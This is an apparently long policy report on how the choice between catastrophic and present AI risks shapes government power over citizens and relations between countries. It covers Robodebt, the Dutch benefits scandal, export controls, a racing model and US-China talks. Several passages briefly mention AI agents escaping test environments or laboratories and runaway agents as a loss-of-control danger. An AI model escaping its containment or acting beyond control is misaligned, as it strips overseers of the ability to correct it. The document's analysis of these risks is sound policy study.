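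Anthropic, a company known for warning of catastrophe, fell out with the military, largely over surveillance, and the lawsuits made public a national security department's emails and internal memos. Anthropic thought the danger in that dispute might come from the government itself. But in the same spring, the two sides quietly cooperated on the threat of hacking, where the danger came from outside attackers.

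Two other factors predict secrecy better than the type of risk does: whether publication would help an attacker, and whether anyone has a legal duty to report. Attackers could use a published method for breaking encryption, whether officials consider it a catastrophic risk or a tool for bank fraud, but knowing how many times an agent has escaped its test environment would not help them. Anthropic had to report to investors when it prepared to sell shares, but no comparable duty seems to have brought the Medicare breach to the Australian government's attention in June.

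A law could let Anthropic keep its research methods from the public and competitors but require it to show them to a government inspector, who could then publish a conclusion. Such an inspector would depend less on the company's goodwill than METR does. But inspections would also give the government detailed knowledge of the most capable models, which it might want to use for its own purposes.

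## How does the choice of risk change what governments can do to citizens?

Governments could use the most capable models to watch or punish their citizens. So far, much of the best-documented harm from government automation has come from far simpler software. Officials in the Netherlands and Australia used such software to pursue hundreds of thousands of people for money many of them didn't owe. Both countries are democracies with independent courts, yet it took years to stop the officials.

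### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using an algorithm to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be wrong. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) explains that the system treated an applicant's nationality as a risk factor. Officials stopped some families' benefits without reviewing their cases individually, or rejected claims over minor irregularities, and then demanded the money back.

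The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in early 2021 (WTOP, *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022). Later that year, the country's data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million and called its use of data on dual nationality "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper" (IAPP, *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*).

Repairing the damage has cost far more than the fine. The government told parliament in written answers that the cost had reached about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025 (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). It had recognised 43,753 victims by then, and parents received about €40,400 on average after a full assessment. Judges had ordered the recovery agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and the agency had missed the date in 14,083 of those cases.

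The government recognises these 43,753 people as victims of unfair treatment, but the algorithm didn't necessarily select all of them. The total is also disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. The responsible minister, Sandra Palmen, rejected this in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), arguing that you can't tell from records of letters sent to parents whether officials treated them fairly. She also refused to reassess everyone, which would have been the only way to find out.

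### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, used a simple averaging rule and no machine learning, though it often appears in lists of AI scandals. Professor Anton van den Hengel, who directs an AI research centre in Adelaide, described the scheme in *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures* (Bushell-Embling, 2023) as ordinary human decision-making applied at scale.

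*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court of Australia judgment, describes software that checked whether people on benefits had under-reported their income. The software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported to the benefits agency. Suppose a woman claimed benefits while out of work for half the year, then earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half. Her income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would record A$1,000 of income for each fortnight she was out of work, and would therefore treat her as having hidden income and owing money.

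The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission, later found that the scheme had contributed to several suicides.

The court thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was illegal. It wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation. That judgment now looks too generous towards some of them, because investigators found in March 2026 that two of the six people referred to them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026).

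Victims are still waiting for some of their compensation. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million, on top of refunds and an earlier A$112 million settlement. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments to people who want an individual assessment should start in mid-2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended.

Robodebt was dangerous because the government could accuse one more person at almost no cost, while each person had to find old payslips to prove they owed nothing. More capable AI wouldn't necessarily have made this worse, since it might have accounted for the fact that people on benefits rarely earn the same amount every fortnight. But it would also have made each accusation more convincing, and people who couldn't challenge a simple average of their income would have had even less chance of challenging a model that nobody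 could explain.

### Unrest and facial recognition in China

The Dutch and Australian governments accused people by mistake, or at least without good evidence. In China, local governments have used AI to control people who really were protesting. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and three colleagues compared 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 with records of almost 3 million government contracts. They found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

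The purchases also seem to have reduced unrest. People are more likely to protest in fine weather, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to separate the technology's effect from other reasons for calm. Weather that usually favours protest led to less unrest in places that had bought more facial recognition. The companies also benefited, producing about 49% more software products in the two years after winning a government contract than before it.

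The study relies on news reports of unrest, so it may miss protests that censors kept out of the news. It is still unusually good evidence that AI can strengthen a government against its citizens, and that political control and a successful AI industry can support each other. The usual remedy for biased software is to make it more accurate, which would only have made things worse for the protesters.

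### Combined government data in the United States

US federal agencies have traditionally kept their records separate, partly because the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts sharing. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to share unclassified records with one another to find waste and fraud. The following month the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to help immigration officers find people. The officers asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS matched about 47,000 before a federal judge ordered the sharing to stop that November. The litigation continued into 2026.

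The government also expanded a system called SAVE so that US states could check whole voter rolls against immigration and Social Security records. Texas checked more than 18 million voters and announced in October 2025 that 2,724 were "potential noncitizens". County officials soon found people on the list who had already proved their citizenship.

Like Robodebt, most of this is record matching rather than AI, and 2,724 is a tiny share of 18 million. But a wrong match can stop a citizen from voting or send officers to her home. An AI system would also need combined records to answer questions about anyone in the country. In April 2025 the immigration service agreed to pay the data company Palantir about $30 million for software to help it choose whom to deport and track the results.

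### Too strong for its citizens, or too weak to govern

These cases all involve a government with too much power over its citizens. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, worry equally about a government with too little. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is at least as good as people at every kind of decision. They borrow an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that freedom survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are about equally strong. On one side of the corridor is the "despotic Leviathan", a state that dominates its citizens, and on the other is the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights.

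AI could push a country towards despotism by making surveillance cheap. Police usually watch camera footage after somebody reports a crime, but a model could monitor every camera all the time. Governments could then punish every minor offence, which Bullock and colleagues call "perfect enforcement". Many laws are tolerable only because officials don't enforce them every time. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's self-driving software, which the American road safety agency recalled in 2022 because it rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this too, and the police mostly ignore it.

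AI could also weaken the state. If everyone had capable AI agents, criminals could use them to create false identities and hide money in structures too complicated for a tax inspector to follow. Billions of agents might produce more activity than any ministry could monitor. People who no longer trusted the state to protect them might then turn to companies or armed groups.

The remedies for one danger can make the other worse. A strict system of digital identity would help a government find out who was behind an AI agent, but also track everyone else. Bullock and colleagues hope that new privacy technology could let people prove one fact about themselves without revealing the rest. They also think AI could make government fairer. American tax authorities audit many poor families partly because simple software can check their simple returns, and better AI could examine the complicated returns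 of the rich.

The framework has no measure of where in the corridor a country is. Calling a state strong or weak overall may also be misleading, because it can be despotic towards people on benefits and nearly absent towards an AI company. Australia's government had enough power to pursue 433,000 people for false debts, but it didn't notice the Medicare breach.

### How governments could stop needing their citizens

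*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how citizens could permanently lose their influence without a coup, a rogue AI or even a bad law. Governments now listen to people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and AI could remove that need.

When companies replace workers with AI to keep up with competitors, wages shrink, and governments collect less tax from workers and more from the profits of AI companies. Educating people and keeping them healthy then brings in less tax revenue, so governments have less reason to fund schools and hospitals. "Rentier states", which live off oil or similar income, are a partial precedent. They need little tax from their people and can use that income to buy the loyalty of the army and the rich.

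If AI took over much of the work of the police, the army and the civil service, rulers would no longer have to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd, and AI surveillance might stop the crowd from gathering at all. Officials would also rely on AI to write and interpret laws, which could become too complex for citizens to challenge without AI of their own. Elections could continue, but a government would risk much less by ignoring voters or taking away their rights.

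Taxing AI profits to give everyone an income would solve the economic problem but give the government even more leverage over citizens, because people who once supported the state through their taxes would now depend on it for their living.

A permanent loss of influence would be an existential catastrophe, but it would happen through job loss, surveillance and automated decisions, which usually count as present harms.

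### Would it really happen?

One objection is that voters don't get their power from paying taxes. Pensioners and unemployed people pay little tax on wages, yet politicians court pensioners. This is a good reason to doubt that democracy would disappear as soon as wages fell. It is less reassuring about the long run, because those voters live among millions of workers and soldiers whom the state still needs, and nobody has seen a democracy in which hardly anyone's work matters.

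The evidence from oil states is also weaker than it looks. Norway became rich from oil and remained one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because its institutions were strong before it found oil. In a 2011 study, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that oil and mineral wealth didn't generally make them more authoritarian. Other researchers dispute this. If Haber and Menaldo are right, the main historical precedent for gradual disempowerment mostly doesn't hold, though oil never replaced a country's soldiers and civil servants as AI might.

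Citizens could also use AI to defend themselves. An AI adviser could have explained to a Robodebt victim why averaging was wrong and drafted her appeal within minutes. If AI systems did what people wanted, people could presumably ask them to help preserve democracy. *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that competition might still push everyone to hand more decisions to AI, even if each system served its own user faithfully. Whether people could agree to stop is hardest to predict. They have sometimes agreed to hold back other technologies, but seldom when the countries or companies that did so had so much to lose.

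So far there is little sign that the process is far advanced. The paper notes that labour has received around 60% of American national income for more than a century. A lasting fall in that share, together with a shift in taxation from wages to AI profits, would be a warning well before anyone lost the vote, and governments would have time to act if they were still willing to.

### When AI becomes a matter of survival

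Governments that give priority to preventing catastrophe may acquire new powers over citizens to do so. Political scientists use the term securitisation for presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional powers seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security*. It holds that a leader who convinces the public that something threatens the nation's survival can break rules that would normally apply. The theory covers real threats as well as false ones, because it is about what people allow once they believe in a threat.

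One way a government can guard against extinction from AI is compute monitoring, which requires companies to report their largest training runs. President Biden's 2023 order set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, which only a few companies could reach, so it hardly affected ordinary people. But Bullock and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need about 1/64 as many after four years and about 1/4,000 as many after eight. To keep track of the same dangerous ability, a government would have to keep lowering the threshold, and would eventually be watching universities, small firms and perhaps private individuals.

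Governments also gain the power to keep information about AI secret. Officials have good reason to classify instructions a model produces for making a pathogen. They may be tempted to classify the model's use in policing as well, and citizens can't challenge a system they don't know exists.

Governments can easily reuse emergency powers. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, as the basis for his reporting rule, which was meant to help officials learn about dangerous models. The Trump administration later threatened to use the same law against Anthropic because it wanted to use the company's model more freely. Both administrations could turn to the Act because Congress had written it very broadly.

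The US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 supports the worry. Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days, and the National Security Agency later relied on it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans who were not suspected of any wrongdoing. The public learned of this in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about it, and the bulk collection ended in 2015.

People who put existential risk first can draw a different lesson from the same history. Americans lost some of their privacy because the government failed to prevent an attack, so preventing an AI disaster might protect freedom better than waiting for one. The risk to citizens also depends on whom the government watches. Nuclear inspectors don't need to read citizens' emails, and inspectors in a few dozen data centres wouldn't either. That risk is much smaller if the law names the facilities officials may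 inspect, forbids them to use the information for other purposes and expires unless the legislature renews it.

### Rights against officials, and their exemptions

Rules on present harms are more likely to limit what officials can do. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving people a clear way to seek review of automated decisions. It also recommended that departments explain in plain language how their systems work and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms, and it proposed a body to audit such systems for fairness and bias. An expert who saw the averaging rule in 2015 could have found the mistake in an afternoon, without the years that 433,000 separate appeals would have taken.

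The European Union's AI Act goes further by banning some uses of AI. Since February 2025 it has forbidden governments and companies from scoring people on their social behaviour when this leads to them being treated badly without justification or in an unrelated context. They also may not build face databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet. The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Police normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority first, but in an urgent case they can start without it if they apply within 24 hours.

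None of this applies to AI that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption also covers private contractors. An intelligence service could therefore run a system that the act would forbid the police to use, if national law allowed it. If the police also use that system for ordinary crime, its use is no longer exclusively for national security and the act applies.

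The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, left a similar gap in its convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Countries that join don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it doesn't cover national defence. Under the convention, security activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. A citizen can cite that requirement in court, but doesn't get the convention's own procedures for challenging a decision.

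These exemptions would have made no difference in the Dutch and Australian cases, because welfare payments are not plausibly a matter of national security. They matter much more for surveillance of protesters, migrants and journalists, which governments often do justify on security grounds. In those cases, the exemptions leave citizens to rely for protection on other laws or on a supplier's contract terms, as when Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans.

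Securitisation therefore affects present harms as well as catastrophic risks. If a government persuades people that AI in general is a security matter, more of its own uses of AI will fit the exemption, and rights that look strong in the legal text will apply in fewer cases.

### China's rules on content and labels

Rules against present harms can also increase a government's power over speech. China has some of the world's most detailed rules of this kind. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms let users switch off personalised recommendations, forbid companies from using customers' data to charge some of them unfairly high prices, and require delivery platforms to protect drivers' rights. Many Western campaigners have asked for the same protections.

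China's 2023 rules on generative AI prohibit discrimination and protect privacy, but they also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine state power or national unity. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, including both discrimination by ethnicity, sex and age and incitement to subvert the state. Developers had to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of the ones they tested. A company therefore uses much the same process to stop its chatbot from insulting women and from discussing the government's crimes.

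Since September 2025, China's labelling rules have required AI-generated text, images, sound and video to carry a label that people can notice, and the files to contain hidden data that identifies the source. Platforms have to check for that data and mark content they suspect is AI-generated. This helps people recognise deepfakes and fraud. But if a user asks for a version without the noticeable label, the provider must record who received it and keep the record for at least six months. Chinese internet services also have to verify users' real identities, so the record could help police trace a satirical video to the person who made it.

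A labelling rule could instead require a notice that a video is artificial, without requiring anyone to record who asked for it. American satirists can also challenge such laws in court, while Chinese satirists have no comparable court to turn to. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it restricted too much legitimate speech, including parody.

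## How does the choice of risk change relations between countries?

If AI might cause a catastrophe that crosses borders, each country's safety depends partly on how careful the others are, and no government can pass laws for a rival. This can push rivals to cooperate, because they would all lose from a system nobody could control. It can also push them to race, if they believe the first country to build very powerful AI will dominate the rest for good. Present harms create less of this pressure. Brazilians are better off if Brazil protects job applicants from biased software, even if its neighbours don't.

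### A model of the choice

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose between racing and holding back, which means developing AI slowly enough to test it properly. If both hold back, each scores 50. If only one races, it scores 80 and the other scores 10. If both race, neither gains a lasting lead and each scores 30. But any race may end in a catastrophe, which scores −100 for both. Let *r* be the probability of catastrophe if at least one country races. The expected score from racing alone is then

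80 × (1 − *r*) − 100 × *r* = 80 − 180*r*.

The table shows the expected scores for two values of *r*, with A's score first.

| | *r* = 10%, B holds back | *r* = 10%, B races | *r* = 30%, B holds back | *r* = 30%, B races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50, 50 | −1, 62 | 50, 50 | −23, 26 |
| A races | 62, −1 | 17, 17 | 26, −23 | −9, −9 |

At 10%, A should race whatever B does, because racing scores 62 rather than 50 if B holds back, and 17 rather than −1 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and score 17, although both would have preferred the 50 they would get if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

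When *r* is 30%, A does better by holding back if B does too (50 against 26). If B races, A does better by racing as well (−9 against −23), because holding back alone would not remove the danger. Racing together and holding back together are therefore both stable. The second becomes stable only when *r* passes one in six, or about 17%.

Above that point, A's choice depends on how much it trusts B. When *r* is 30%, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 37% likely to do the same. When *r* is 20%, A needs to be about 73% sure. Countries can therefore cooperate with little trust when they are badly frightened, but they need inspections when they are only moderately worried.

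The two governments may also disagree about the risk. If A believes it is 30% and B believes it is 10%, B will race, and A will race too once it realises this. Because one sceptical government is enough to start a race, shared evidence about the danger can matter as much as inspections. A government may also distrust a rival's warnings, since a country that frightened others into slowing down could pull ahead.

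These scores are invented, and the result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that were 60 instead of 80, holding back together would become stable at a risk of only about 6%. People who expect AI to spread slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, therefore have less reason to fear losing a race. In the model, a second racer also adds no danger. If instead B's racing alone carried a 30% risk, and A's joining raised it above about 41%, A should hold back even though B was racing.

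### Export controls and the compute gap

The United States has acted as if there were much to gain from leading in advanced AI. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the real target of the controls is advanced AI, which takes enormous amounts of compute to train.

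Controls like these do almost nothing about present harms, because biased hiring software can run on chips that anyone can buy. A focus on the most powerful models therefore gives influence to countries that control the supply of chips, while a focus on harmful products gives more influence to countries with many customers, such as the members of the European Union. Foreign companies follow EU rules to sell there.

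The gap in compute is wide. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres had as much compute as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 has now.

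One site doesn't represent a whole country, but production figures show a similar gap. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei's chips to provide about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia's this year. They think export controls make it unlikely that Huawei will catch up by 2030.

The gap between models is much smaller. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open model was about six months behind.

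Several things could explain how a country with so much less compute stays so close. Its developers can learn from published methods. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the true gap is probably larger than three months. And benchmarks measure how good a model is, not how many copies a country can run. A government that wanted a million agents to do research or attack networks would feel a chip shortage much more than one that wanted a high test score.

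China has also obtained chips despite the controls. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how TSMC made about 3 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon inside chips) for a company that was secretly acting for Huawei. Together the dies could provide as much compute as about a million H100s. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that they were expected to get the equivalent of a million H100s this way in 2026, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times the capacity of Horinger.

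In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced a rule against using data centres in third countries to get round the restrictions.

Controls can also speed up the rival industry they are meant to hold back. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), warned that exporting three million of Nvidia's second-tier H200 chips in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Washington allowed some H200 sales under licence, but China ordered few. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said this was because China wanted to build its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. If China replaces American chips,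 Washington will lose most of this leverage.

### Could countries deter one another?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed close to dominating the others through AI, a rival would sabotage its project, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by striking its data centres. If every country expected this, none would gain much by trying to dominate.

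In the model, deterrence works by lowering the value of racing alone. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, racing alone is no longer worthwhile once the threat of sabotage cuts that value from 80 to below about 67. So a rival can deter a project without being certain of stopping it. Hendrycks and his co-authors also point out that countries already spy on and hack one another, so part of the threat exists without any agreement.

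Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of responding to an attack that everyone would notice, but progress in AI is hard to see from outside. Even with good satellite images and sales records, Cottier and Bye's 90% confidence interval for one data centre runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and satellite images can't show whether a developer has found a better training method. A government that waits for proof may act too late, so it has a reason to strike on suspicion. If the target is a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons, a strike meant to prevent an AI catastrophe could start a nuclear war.

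### Could a treaty work?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes two institutions modelled on nuclear ones. An international agency would check whether each country regulated its frontier developers properly. Under a separate agreement, countries without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. This would turn export controls from an American weapon into a shared rule. The proposal takes advantage of how few companies can make the chips.

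Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, want to go further. In November 2025 they published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track chips and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. (Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence within the United States, but a national law would not bind China.)

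Verification is the hardest part of an agreement to limit AI. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no system of inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Inspectors could count chips more easily than they could find a hidden laboratory, because large data centres need a lot of power and cooling. But they would struggle to monitor ideas, and a ban on research would require them to watch scientists as well as machines. The limits on compute would also have to keep falling as training methods improved.

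Supporters argue that verification is meant for countries that don't trust each other. In the model, inspections help most when governments are worried enough to want a deal but not frightened enough to hold back without proof that the other side is doing the same. Neither the United States nor China has agreed to such inspections.

### What the United States and China have agreed

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. Their announcements are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for all AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Bessent said he wanted the two sides to reach a common understanding of the main dangers, including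 runaway agents and attacks by groups that no government controls (信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*).

These dangers could harm both countries, and they can discuss them without either giving up its place in the race. Before the next meeting, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

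Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation that suppressed AI, and the new American rule on renting chips took effect.

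The most concrete result concerned war. AsiaOne reports Bessent as saying that the two presidents agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is much broader than the similar promise Xi and President Biden made in November 2024, which covered the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. Bessent referred once to "any military decisions" and once to launching a "major military operation". Under the second version, a general could approve an attack and leave AI to choose every target.

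The incident channel may be more useful than the promise, but it too lacks detail. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. A warning about an escaped agent could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not show either side whether the other was holding back, which the model requires for a truce. The two presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

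Bessent saw no conflict between holding talks and racing for the lead. He argued that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use for cyberattacks. That could be true of cyberattacks, but a lead is a poor defence against loss of control, because being first would not make a system that escaped from an American laboratory any safer.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

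Wider meetings have given more countries a seat, but attention to catastrophe faded as the hosts changed.

| Summit | Who set the agenda | Main subjects | Who did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Britain | Dangers of frontier models | All 28 countries present signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Safety, innovation and inclusion | China joined the ministers' session but did not sign its statement |
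| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Public goods, work, culture and investment | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Access to AI, development and social benefits | The United States, China and Britain all signed |

Each summit host chose subjects that suited it. Britain is the home of Google DeepMind and wanted to lead in testing frontier models. France used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of planned AI investment. India, which has a huge number of AI users but no leading developer, stressed wider access to the technology.

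Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration for different reasons. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal well enough with national security. Vice-President Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. About 60 countries signed, including China, which had been less willing to endorse the Seoul summit's more specific statement on severe risks.

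The New Delhi summit regained American support with a broad, voluntary text that more than 80 countries endorsed, but the American delegation told the meeting that it rejected global governance of AI. The history suggests that hosts can change what ministers discuss, but get the largest countries to sign mainly by asking little of them.

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain changed the name of its AI Safety Institute, announced at the time of Bletchley, to the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, including fraud and images of child abuse, and that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June, the United States also dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

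The British change doesn't fit a simple choice between existential risk and present harms, because the institute still works on fraud but no longer on discrimination, and both are present harms. Its remaining subjects all involve an enemy or a criminal, so its work now overlaps more with that of police and intelligence agencies than with that of equality regulators.

### Countries outside the leading group

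Most countries have no frontier developer and little influence over the countries that do. In *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) of Utrecht University warn that without inclusive global rules such countries will form a "legislative periphery", dependent on others' decisions about their rights and needs. They describe two injustices that could follow. One is cultural imposition, in which powerful countries export their laws and values along with their technology. The other is hermeneutical injustice, in which people can't get a harm recognised because the shared concepts for describing it leave out their experience.

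Work to make AI safer can also cause present harm. In January 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to train a filter for ChatGPT to detect such content. Countries that use the filter could easily overlook those workers when discussing AI safety among themselves.

In *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, Ashby argues that the G7, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the British-led summit had too much influence over the debate. A wider group might have given more attention to repressive governments' surveillance systems, or to risk scores that shut millions of people out of banking. She still wants that group to consider catastrophic risks, since a few countries' decisions about nuclear weapons already endanger everyone else. She would give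 a larger role to the United Nations (UN) and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries.

Export controls give the complaint a material basis. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) treats them as structural power, which comes from holding a position that others depend on. The American rule of November 2026 affects even countries that aren't its target. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the US government fears that the chips will end up in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Qualifying customers with headquarters in the United States are exempt, although exporters must report those sales. A Malaysian company may therefore have to wait for US permission to equip a data centre in its own country,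 while a qualifying American competitor there doesn't.

A safety treaty could make such an advantage permanent. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament, while the other members gave up the right to build any. India called this discriminatory and never joined. A similar treaty for AI might forbid newcomers to train frontier models while the leaders kept using theirs. But the nuclear treaty probably helped keep the number of nuclear-armed countries down to nine, which has also benefited people in countries without the bomb.

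There are practical objections to moving everything to the UN. Only a few governments can stop a frontier company from training a model, so an agreement among them could reduce the danger much faster than talks among 193 countries. Governments also don't always represent the people AI harms, and many members of the Non-Aligned Movement use the surveillance tools that Ashby worries about. Gwagwa and Mollema argue from principle and don't measure what weaker countries lose under present arrangements. But a small group can negotiate limits on its own frontier models without also deciding who else may buy chips, and the case for excluding other countries from the decision about chips is much weaker.

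### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies that give every member country some part in the discussion. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and other groups discuss policy. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

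Neither body can inspect a company or order a government to do anything. The panel may not recommend particular policies, and its mandate excludes military AI. It could still help with the problem of the sceptical government. If A and B accepted the same estimate of the danger, a misjudgment by one of them would be less likely to cause a race. A panel with members from poorer countries could also document harms that British or American researchers seldom study.

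That depends on whether the leading countries believe the panel. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States, home to most of the leading developers, voting against.

### The decision on autonomous weapons

Military AI has its own forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement that nearly all the others want. The UN General Assembly doesn't need consensus, and in December 2024 it passed a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to 3, but such resolutions aren't binding.

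On 21 November 2026 the convention's members agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write a text. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that members did not decide whether the text would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

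Autonomous weapons concern both sides of the argument over priorities. A drone that mistakes a farmer for a soldier causes a present harm, while two automated forces might start a much larger war by reacting to each other faster than their commanders can follow. Smaller countries have a strong interest in rules against both dangers, because they are more likely to face these weapons than to own the best ones.

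The promise that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, two days before the Geneva decision, would do little for the farmer if it covers only the launch of major operations. The rules could go further and specify how much control a person must have over each attack. But according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the Pentagon wants a new command that unites its drone programmes to begin operating by 1 October 2027, about a year before the experts' text is due.

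## Which risks did the European Union regulate first, and which did it postpone?

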